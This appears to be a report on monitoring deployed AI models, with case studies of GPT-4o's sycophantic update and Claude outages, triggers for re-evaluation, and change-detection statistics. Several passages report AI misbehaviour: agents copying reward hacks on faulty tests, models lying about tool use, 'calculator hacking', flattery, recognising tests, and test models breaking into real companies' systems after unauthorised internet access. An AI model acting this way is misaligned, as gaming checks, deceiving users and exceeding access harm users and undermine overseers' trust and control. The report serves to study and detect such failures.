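| Before 24 April | Some expert testers say that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decides to launch |
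| 24 and 25 April | OpenAI releases the update to users |
| 27 April | OpenAI recognises the problem and changes the system prompt late that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The failure appeared all at once, but testers had given some warning before the release. OpenAI weighed their concerns against good results elsewhere, decided to launch, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

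The other results were good partly because nobody had tested for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of pre-launch testing. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but sycophancy affected ordinary ones.

OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added the same kind of rating to the model's training. If people like being flattered, a model that learns to flatter them will do well in such a comparison, so a longer trial would probably have been just as reassuring.

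Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it took about two days to restore the old version, and the prompt change reduced much of the harm before that. A full re-evaluation could have taken weeks. When an update causes serious harm, a signal trigger should therefore lead to a quick fix or a return to the old version before the re-evaluation. Similarly, NAVAIR says that a crew may be able to wait for a convenient time to make a repair when monitoring detects a coming failure, but may have to act at once when it finds a hidden failure that has already happened.

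### Claude's serving faults

A few months later, faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a routing error, a faulty setting and a bug that new code exposed.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing error begins, sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers |
| 25 and 26 August | The faulty setting and the new code start to corrupt answers from several models |
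| 29 August | A routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers makes the routing error worse, and complaints jump |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 to 4 September | Anthropic reverses the faulty setting, starts correcting the routing and withdraws the new code from Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic withdraws the new code from Opus 3 |
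| 18 September | The routing correction reaches the last cloud service that needs it |

The first signs were scattered complaints in early August. A fuller copy of the post-mortem, Anthropic (2026), explains that the company found these hard to tell from normal variation and opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Customers waited longer for an explanation. The company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), has an entry dated 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began, that describes the error as already resolved.

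The people whose requests were misrouted on 5 August had no warning. But the problem did not become widespread until 29 August, so for most Sonnet 4 users the early errors were a warning, and Anthropic had 24 days to find the problem.

A small error like this is easy to miss. If each request has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, there is a 45% chance that a test sending 100 requests through the public service will have none misrouted. Even a misrouted request might return a good answer. When the misrouting was at its worst, the same test would almost certainly have reached the wrong servers many times.

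Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules stopped engineers from freely reading the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also overlapped and had different symptoms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the routine change it had made that day.

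The new code exposed a fault that had been hidden for months. The software that prepares Claude to run on Google's chips sometimes discarded the most likely next word. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for what looked like a simpler problem, and it happened to hide this one too. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then appeared only under some conditions, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

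In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), commenter Mike Hearn points to an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. Such a test might have caught this bug before release if it had recreated the right conditions. It would have been less useful for the routing error, which came from how the parts of the service fit together.

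### Claude Code in 2026

The three changes that reduced the quality of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in March and April 2026 are also well documented. Anthropic had warning about one of them, a lower reasoning setting, before shipping it on 4 March, because its own tests showed slightly lower intelligence. It judged that faster answers were worth the loss, but users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April. A more sensitive test might not have changed Anthropic's decision to ship.

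Anthropic explains that the bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning appeared only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour, so it did not affect most sessions. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the company's own use of the product. An unrelated display change also hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug shipped on 26 March. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

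Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, along with the related code they needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. A better reviewer could therefore have caught the bug before it reached users.

Some signs were also visible outside the company. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing the code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's post-mortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms in the two accounts closely match.

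### What a fixed schedule would have found

Most of these faults were too short for quarterly tests to find reliably. If a test falls on a random day, the chance that it happens during a fault is roughly the fault's length divided by the time between tests.

| Fault | Length | Quarterly test | Monthly test | Weekly test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 5 days | 5% | 17% | 71% |
| Routing error in Sonnet 4 | 30 days | 33% | 100% | 100% |
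| Corrupted text in Sonnet 4 | 8 days | 9% | 27% | 100% |
| Lower reasoning setting in Claude Code | 34 days | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Forgotten reasoning in Claude Code | 15 days | 16% | 50% | 100% |
| Limit on reply length in Claude Code | 4 days | 4% | 13% | 57% |

On average, a quarterly test would have fallen during about one of these six faults. Some serving faults are shorter. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) mentions one that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. A weekly test would have had about a one-in-three chance of falling within that period.

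These percentages are also the best case for scheduled testing, because they assume that the test would have detected the fault. OpenAI had no sycophancy test to repeat. Anthropic was already running regular evaluations in August 2025, and they did not detect the decline.

Different additions to the schedule would have helped with different faults. A sycophancy test before launch could have stopped the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI has since promised to include one. A sensitive test running continuously on the public service could have caught the routing error in the 24 days before it spread, and Anthropic promised to run its evaluations this way. Catching the forgetting bug required a test that left a session idle for more than an hour and then resumed it, which could have been scheduled for any date if someone had thought to include it.

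The record also makes scheduled testing look less useful than it is. Each of these faults became public because many people use the products for conversation or programming and could tell that something was wrong. A broken biological weapons filter would probably draw no complaints, and it could stay broken for months or years, long enough for even a quarterly test to find it.

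## Which signals could justify a re-evaluation

Even before anyone complains, developers can find signs that a model may need testing again. They know what they have changed in the system, and they can ask it the same questions every day to see whether its answers change, track what people use it for, and measure how often it misbehaves. They can also learn from attackers, researchers and other companies. Most of these signals justify only a light check at first, and its result shows whether a full re-evaluation should follow.

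### Known changes to the system

A change log records how the system in use differs from the one the company tested. It gives the earliest warning of any signal, because the company can test a planned change before it reaches users. But it is hard to tell which changes matter, since some important ones alter neither the model nor its safeguards.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when AI agents can see each other's work. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. Vaid told them not to write code aimed at passing the test, and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared file listing each teammate's latest code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted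 cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both settings, so a safety test of single agents would have missed the problem. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work. When Vaid added one sentence telling agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty team file, 4 of 68 did.

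Once agents are running, a monitor may have little time to catch cheating that spreads between them. In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

Every task was a programming problem, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. The results therefore show how easily cheating can spread, but not how often it would start among a company's own agents. They are still good evidence that connecting agents to one another should count as a change trigger.

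A change of that kind warrants a full re-evaluation before launch, with tests of agents working together. So do new weights and new tools that let a model act in the outside world. A routine edit to a prompt or a setting usually needs only a light check, such as *RADE*'s count of stored requests that get a different kind of outcome after the edit.

### Shifts in the answers to fixed questions

A company can ask a deployed model the same questions every day and compare the answers with the model's answers at release. This can reveal changes that nobody logged, such as a fault in a server setting, and hidden failures on the topics the questions cover.

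Fixed questions are much worse at showing how a model behaves in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a set of these questions that OpenAI uses in its launch decisions, made up of real requests that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate of some kind of banned content in live use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The fixed questions predicted the direction correctly in seven of them, about as often as a coin toss would.

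On fixed questions about violent crime, for example, the share of bad replies rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in live use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. On the extremism questions, every model had a perfect score, even though bad replies in live use rose from 0.1 to 2 per 100,000. A company should keep some questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, because small changes don't show up when the score is perfect.

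These results come from comparisons of successive models. Fixed questions may work better for detecting a change in a single model, since any clear difference in its answers shows that something has changed, even if the effect on users is unclear.

Models can also recognise many tests, which may make their answers misleading. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the samples from each standard evaluation as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Tests that use questions from real conversations are harder to recognise.

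When a system's answers to the same questions shift, staff should first repeat the questions, read the answers that changed and look for a cause in the change log. If the shift is real and the log shows no cause, the company no longer knows what system it is running, which is a good reason for a full re-evaluation.

### Shifts in what users ask for

A model can behave as it did in testing and still become more dangerous if people start using it for something the tests didn't cover. A company can detect this change in use by tracking how conversations divide among topics, tools and languages. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for this, Clio, which groups similar chats and has Claude label each group.

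Changes in use can show up well before any harm. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which accounts of using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to become much more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone counting the posts could have spotted the trend almost as it happened, and might have asked for tests of emotional reliance long before the sycophantic update of April 2025. Forum posts are only a rough measure of use, though, because people choose what to write about.

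Ordinary shifts in what people ask seem to have a moderate effect on how often a model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from when GPT-5.2 was in use and on conversations from its own deployment. If the change in requests had been the only source of error in their forecasts, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They warn that a major new feature could change people's requests much more.

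Inputs can also change without any change in what users want. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested an AI agent that sorts security alerts at a large company, closing the harmless ones and passing the rest to human analysts. On alerts about possible theft of login details, its accuracy was 91% for the alerts used to develop its instructions but 54% for later ones. Nearly 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs the agent had not encountered before, such as newly installed security software. It correctly closed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. A simple count of unfamiliar programs would have given warning of the drop in accuracy.

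New kinds of requests warrant a light check of the model on a sample of them. They warrant a full re-evaluation if the company judged the model safe partly because it expected nobody to make such requests.

### Rates of misbehaviour in live use

A company can measure misbehaviour directly by taking a random sample of conversations and having another model grade the replies. This works best for fairly common problems, such as lying about completed work. Some users will already have received bad replies by the time the company detects the problem. The company also needs something to compare the rate of misbehaviour with.

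A developer could re-evaluate a deployed model if it gives bad replies far more often than forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to make that forecast, which the company uses to assess models before release. Staff take recent conversations with an old model, delete its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. The share of bad replies among these replacements is the forecast for live use. After release, staff grade real conversations in the same way, so the live rate can be compared with the forecast.

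OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It measured error as:

$$E = \max\left(\frac{r_{forecast}}{r_{live}},\ \frac{r_{live}}{r_{forecast}}\right)$$

The error is the ratio between the forecast and live rates, so a forecast that is half or twice the true rate has an error of 2. The median error was 1.5, and OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger. Across 13 cases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times, compared with seven for the fixed questions.

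Williams and colleagues found that, overall, the simulation forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour no better than simply assuming that every rate would stay as it had been for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

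The table shows the five behaviours that were more than twice as common in GPT-5.4 as the simulation predicted, and one that it predicted well. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
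| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

A trigger set at twice the forecast would have fired for all but the first of these. It would have detected a large, real increase over GPT-5.2 in emotional reliance, extremism and calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Made-up facts had become only slightly more common, and claims of real-world experiences had become rarer. A trigger set at five times the forecast would have fired only for calculator hacking, which is a fairly minor fault, so the trigger should be set lower for more harmful behaviours.

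Lying about tools more than tripled, but it would not have set off either trigger because the simulation had predicted the increase. A company has to act on such a forecast before release. It also needs a limit for rates that are unacceptable whether or not it expected them.

A live rate above the forecast may mean the forecast was wrong. Williams and colleagues think most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product. As a light check to help find the cause, the company can replay recent conversations through the model already in use. If the replay gives about the same rate as the original forecast, a change in users' requests probably isn't responsible, and staff should look at the product around the model or at the simulation.

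Live rates also change for other reasons. The typical behaviour's rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model arrived, although OpenAI also updated system prompts during those periods. The comparison can be slow too. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's live rates from the seventh to the twenty-first day after release, but it withdrew GPT-4o's sycophantic update within a week of releasing it. Daily measurement would be more useful for faults like that one.

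The same method can cover agents, but a candidate model with access to real tools could do damage during the simulation. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools. It tested this on 120,000 records of its employees' coding agents. When the imitating model had access to the original files and past tool responses, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

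The method can't reliably detect rare, severe failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. The ChatGPT study also left out business accounts, programmers' use through the API and conversations with attached files, so it would have missed a problem confined to any of these.

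For most behaviours, a high rate warrants a light check to see whether the increase is real. A full re-evaluation makes sense if the rate of a serious misbehaviour stays above its limit after that check, or if the rates of several kinds of misbehaviour rise together without a known cause.

### New ways past safeguards

Attackers make up a tiny share of users, so a successful jailbreak may hardly affect the average rate of misbehaviour. The company therefore has to learn of jailbreaks from outside reports, hired testers and public forums. It can then measure whether the method works on its own models, which requests it works for and how much skill it takes. These results are relevant to the risk of deliberate misuse, including help with weapons and cyberattacks.

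How much warning a company gets depends mostly on who finds the method. A researcher who reports it privately gives the company time to respond, while a criminal may use it for months without telling anyone. The European Commission's Code of Practice bars companies from retaliating against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, which is meant to encourage private reports. Companies also can't delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. In most cases, a company has about six weeks to fix the weakness and test the repair before attackers can read about it.

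A new jailbreak warrants a light check on the day the company learns of it. Staff can try the method, and variations on it, against every deployed model with requests on each of the most dangerous topics. If it works on only one topic, they can repair the safeguard for that topic and test it again. If it works on most topics, the refusals that the safety assessment relied on no longer provide much protection, and the company should fully re-evaluate the affected models.

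The company may need to act before either test is finished. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of restriction: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, switching off features, forbidding some uses and withdrawing the model. They suggest matching the restriction to the threat. For instance, filtering replies suits the threat of dangerous biological designs, while limiting the number of replies would slow the production of misinformation.

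### User reports and near misses

Individual complaints about a model are often hard to interpret, but a count of similar ones can show a pattern. Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people report specific experiences with an AI system to an organisation, which could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The organisation combines the reports over time and takes action it has agreed in advance when certain patterns appear.

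Their main model is VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. One report doesn't show that a vaccine caused the problem, so officials look for a particular problem that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. An AI company could do something similar by comparing the number of reports it receives, O, with the number it would expect:

$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{O}{bN}$$

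Here b is the usual number of reports per conversation and N is the number of conversations in the period. For example, if a company usually gets two reports of dangerous medical advice per million conversations, it would expect 100 in a week with 50 million conversations. If it receives 300, the ratio of actual to expected reports is 3. Dividing by the number of conversations stops the trigger from firing just because the product has become more popular.

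The company should count each kind of harm separately, and each group of users where it can. Doctors first identified heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination as a general problem, and later analysis of VAERS reports suggested that the higher risk was limited to younger men. A fault that affects only one language or one kind of medical question could similarly go unnoticed if the company looks only at totals.

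Collecting complaints is not enough if nobody counts them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about banks to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analysing them together.

The case for aggregated reporting of AI problems is mostly by analogy. Dai and colleagues propose it in a position paper that sets no numerical threshold for action, and they know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Some people are also much more likely to report problems than others. The paper contrasts GPT-4o's flattery, which inspired funny and alarming posts on Twitter, with accounts on Reddit of people developing spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Some of those delusions began weeks before the April update, but they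 didn't lead to as decisive a response as the flattery did. The problem was probably harder to fix, and a person with a delusion may not think there is anything to report.

A rise in user reports warrants a light check of the behaviour they describe. Reports usually come too late to prevent the first harm, but they can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, need a different rule. They are too rare to count in this way, and a single one can be very informative. For example, OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. After a near miss, the company should find out what prevented the harm. If a safeguard worked as intended, a light check of that safeguard may be enough. If only luck prevented the harm, the company's safety assessment was wrong about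 something important, which justifies a full re-evaluation.

### News about methods and other models

Some evidence comes from outside the company and isn't about its own system. For example, a newly published method for drawing out a model's abilities can mean that old test scores understate them. This matters mainly for dangerous capabilities, and the warning can be useful if the company reads about the method before many attackers can use it.

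Evidence that a model has become more capable is more urgent if the model was already close to a dangerous level. The Code of Practice requires companies to leave a safety margin when they decide that a risk is acceptable, and the margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment. Suppose a company treats 60% on a test of laboratory skills as dangerous, and its model scored 45% at release. If the company tries a new prompting method on a sample of the questions and the model scores 54%, more than half of the margin is gone, and a full re-evaluation would be sensible. If the model scores 46%, the company could record the result and wait.

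Flaws in other companies' models are weaker evidence, because similar models can behave very differently. In Vaid's experiments, seeing one accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for its newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A company that reads about such a flaw should run a light check for it in its own models rather than assume they do or don't have it.

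Someone has to look for this news, and the Code suggests literature reviews, searches of incident databases and interviews with experts, among other methods. A company may also learn from journalists that people have misused its model, as in a hypothetical example from O'Brien and colleagues. Such misuse justifies restrictions and a full re-evaluation, but the company learns of it after the harm has occurred.

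### Matching the response to the signal

Chen and colleagues propose two triggers for updating their security agent, one for serious mistakes and one for gradual decline. For the hard trigger, people check a sample of the alerts the agent has closed. If they find even one real threat, the company must update the agent immediately. The soft trigger fires when accuracy falls significantly below its recent average, for example by more than two standard deviations (a measure of normal variation). It is meant to prompt an update before the agent misses a threat.

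The results suggest why a company would want both the soft and hard triggers. For alerts about stolen login details, accuracy fell sharply but the agent still caught every real threat, so only the soft trigger could have fired. For alerts about suspicious programs on company computers, accuracy was 76% on the alerts used to develop the agent's instructions and 78% on later ones, so the soft trigger would probably not have fired. But the agent caught every threat in the earlier alerts and missed 19% of those in the later ones. The hard trigger could have caught this if people checked enough closed alerts.

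Chen and colleagues described these triggers but did not test them. Their triggers also lead to new instructions for the agent, while a safety trigger would lead to more testing. The distinction is still useful for deployed models. One confirmed answer that helps someone build a biological weapon should require action, regardless of average scores. It makes more sense to wait for a clear statistical change before acting on a small increase in flattery.

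The table applies this to each kind of signal. Most of the limits are illustrative, because the sources don't set any, and a company would have to adjust them to its own product.

| Signal | Sample limit | Source of the limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major known change | New weights, a tool that acts in the outside world, or work shared between agents | Illustrative | Full re-evaluation before launch |
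| Minor known change | Any other edit to a prompt, filter or setting | Illustrative | Light check before launch |
| Answers to fixed questions | More than 1% get a different kind of outcome | Illustrative | Longer light check; full re-evaluation if the shift is real and unexplained |
| Dangerous answer to a fixed question | One confirmed case | Illustrative, modelled on the hard trigger of Chen and colleagues | Immediate restriction and repair, then full re-evaluation |
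| Users' requests | A use that the tests left out reaches 1% of conversations | Illustrative | Light check with a sample of those requests |
| Live misbehaviour compared with the forecast | Twice the forecast for serious harms, five times for minor ones | Illustrative | Light check; full re-evaluation if a serious increase persists |
| Decline in accuracy | More than two standard deviations below the recent average | Chen and colleagues, for security alerts | Light check |
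| New jailbreak | Works on one dangerous topic | Illustrative | Repair and light check of that safeguard |
| New jailbreak | Works on most dangerous topics | Illustrative | Immediate restriction, then full re-evaluation |
| User reports | Three times the expected number for one kind of harm | Illustrative; Dai and colleagues set no number | Light check of that behaviour |
| Near miss | One case in which only luck prevented serious harm | Illustrative | Full re-evaluation |
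| Better way to draw out abilities | Uses up half of the safety margin on a sample of questions | Illustrative | Full re-evaluation |
| Flaw in a similar model | One credible report | Illustrative | Light check for the same flaw |

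## Can monitoring tell a real change from noise?

Chance alone can push a measurement past its alert limit. Suppose a company grades 10,000 randomly chosen replies a day and usually finds about 100 bad ones. Some days it will find 90 and other days 110, even if nothing about the model or its users has changed. The company has to decide how high the count must go before anyone acts.

### False alarms, misses and delay

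If the limit is 120, the count will pass it by chance on about 2% of days, which gives seven or eight false alarms a year. If an update makes bad replies a fifth more common, a typical day will bring 120. The count will then pass the limit about every other day, and the company will notice the change after two days on average.

Raising the limit to 130 cuts the false alarms to about one every two years, but the company then takes six days on average to notice the same change. A fault that lasts four days, as the limit on reply length in Claude Code did, would have a nearly even chance of ending before the company noticed it. To reduce both false alarms and delay, the company would have to grade more replies.

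| Replies graded per day | Limit | False alarms | Average time to notice a rise of a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 120 | Seven or eight a year | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 130 | One every two years | 6 days |
| 40,000 | 460 | One every two years | Just over a day |

### Why repeated looking misleads

Researchers often test at the 5% level, which means that if nothing has changed, the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. That may be acceptable for a single test. A company that tests every week for a year should expect 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms, and the chance of at least one is:

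$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{52} \approx 93\%$$

Tracking more behaviours produces more false alarms. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and testing each one weekly at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm a week. Testing each one separately in ten languages would produce about ten a week.

Repeatedly testing a growing dataset causes a similar problem. Suppose staff add each day's results, test the whole dataset and stop as soon as the difference looks significant. The chance of a false alarm is about 19% after ten tests and 32% after fifty, and it approaches 100% if they keep testing indefinitely.

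A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests. Each of the 52 weekly tests then has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one during the year is about 5%. But each test needs about two and a half times as much data to detect the same change as reliably. The remedy also ignores evidence from earlier weeks, which would help detect a small rise that persists.

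### The cumulative-sum chart

The British statistician E. S. Page published a better method in 1954, for inspecting factory output. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small excesses from day to day, so it can reveal a rise too small to stand out on any one day:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - m - k)$$

Here x_t is today's count, m is the usual count and S is the running total. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up in S, and is often set to half the smallest rise worth detecting. The alarm sounds when S passes a limit, h.

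Suppose the usual count is 100 and the company wants to detect a rise of 10, so k is 5. It sets h at 40. Each day, staff add the new count to the running total and subtract 105. If the result is negative, they write zero. In this invented run, bad replies become about a tenth more common from day 4.

| Day | Bad replies | Count minus 105 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 109 | +4 | 4 |
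| 3 | 96 | −9 | 0 |
| 4 | 112 | +7 | 7 |
| 5 | 108 | +3 | 10 |
| 6 | 117 | +12 | 22 |
| 7 | 103 | −2 | 20 |
| 8 | 114 | +9 | 29 |
| 9 | 109 | +4 | 33 |
| 10 | 116 | +11 | 44 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds on the seventh day of the change, although no daily count reached even 120. The total was last at zero on day 3, so staff should start with the change log for the days just after that.

With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about once a year and takes about eight days on average to detect a rise of a tenth. A limit applied to each day separately, with the same false-alarm rate, would take about 25 days.

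These figures assume that the count varies only because of which replies the company happens to grade. Weekends, school terms and news events also change what people ask. If the count varies twice as much from day to day as assumed, the same chart will give a false alarm about every 18 days. OpenAI's live rates varied considerably while a single model was in use, so a company should measure ordinary variation in its own records before choosing a limit. It should also be careful about updating the usual count from recent weeks, because a slow decline can then become part of the baseline.

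### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A cumulative-sum chart will eventually give a false alarm. Some other tests keep the total chance of a false alarm below a fixed level, even if staff check the results after every reply and never stop monitoring.

A company can test for a change by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, that bad replies have become more common. If nothing has changed, the money goes up and down but doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, a result the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. So if the company raises an alarm only when the money reaches $20, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%.

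Suppose the usual rate of bad replies is 1% and the company wants to detect a rise to 2%. Every bad reply doubles the gambler's money, because it is twice as likely under the higher rate. Every acceptable reply multiplies the money by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. After n replies, b of them bad, the gambler has:

$$M = 2^b \times \left(\frac{0.98}{0.99}\right)^{n-b}$$

If 10 of the first 1,000 replies are bad, which is the usual rate, the gambler is down to about 4 cents. If 20 are bad, the gambler has about $50 and the alarm has already sounded. If the true rate is double the usual one from the start, the alarm sounds after about 800 replies on average.

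The method is slower to detect a late change, because by then the gambler is almost broke. After 10,000 ordinary replies, it would take nearly 9,000 more at the doubled rate to sound the alarm. The method therefore works best for comparisons with a clear starting point, such as the first weeks after an update. A cumulative-sum chart works better for open-ended monitoring. In effect, it tops the gambler's money back up to $1 whenever it falls below that, but the company has to accept an occasional false alarm.

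### Rare behaviour

Better statistics can't make up for a lack of cases. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 1 conversation in 10,000, and the company wants to know if that rises to 2. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of conversations it must review is roughly:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.64\sqrt{p_0} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

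Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ is the new one. The 1.64 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The company would need about 80,000 conversations, in which it would expect 8 bad cases at the old rate and 16 at the new one. It would need about 800 conversations for a rise from 1% to 2%, and about 8 million for a rise from one in a million to two in a million.

This assumes the company already knows the old rate. If it has to estimate both rates, it needs about 185,000 conversations from each period.

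The reviewer's mistakes also make a real change harder to detect. An AI grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 would produce ten false flags for every real case. The company would then need roughly 700,000 conversations to detect a rise from about 11 flags per 10,000 to about 12. It can avoid most of this problem by having people check the flags, of which there would be about 90 in a sample of 80,000 conversations.

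Finding no cases at all is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A company that reviews 10,000 conversations and finds none in which the AI gave dangerous help can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At ten million conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 3,000 cases a day. If the reviewer misses half of all cases, the upper limit doubles to about 6 in 10,000.

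In its March review of the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. That is good evidence against frequent, obvious harm, but much weaker evidence against harm that is rare or that nobody would report.

A search can also miss rare events because it leaves out the transcripts that contain them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests because a setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but that search left out a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across this group in August while collecting material for METR and found the fourth break-in, which dated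 from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four break-ins, with no others as serious. Reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have found the missing case, because it wasn't among them.

Deliberate tests avoid much of the problem with rare behaviour, because a tester can send a model 1,000 questions about biological weapons in an afternoon instead of waiting for users to ask them.

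### Detecting silent changes from outside

Outsiders who use a model over the internet can't read its change log, so they have to infer changes from the model's answers.

A change in a model's test results can be hard to interpret. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of the model's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. Critics, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, pointed out that the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running unedited. The drop was therefore partly due to a change in formatting rather than a decline in programming ability.

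The change was still real, and it could have broken software that ran the model's code automatically. But a company would have been wrong to treat it as a loss of ability.

Newer methods are designed to detect any change in a model and are cheap enough to run every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, which is a word or piece of a word. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a probability, and some services return the highest probabilities. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the computers process several users' requests together. The researchers therefore average repeated requests and test whether the averages from two periods differ by more than chance would explain.

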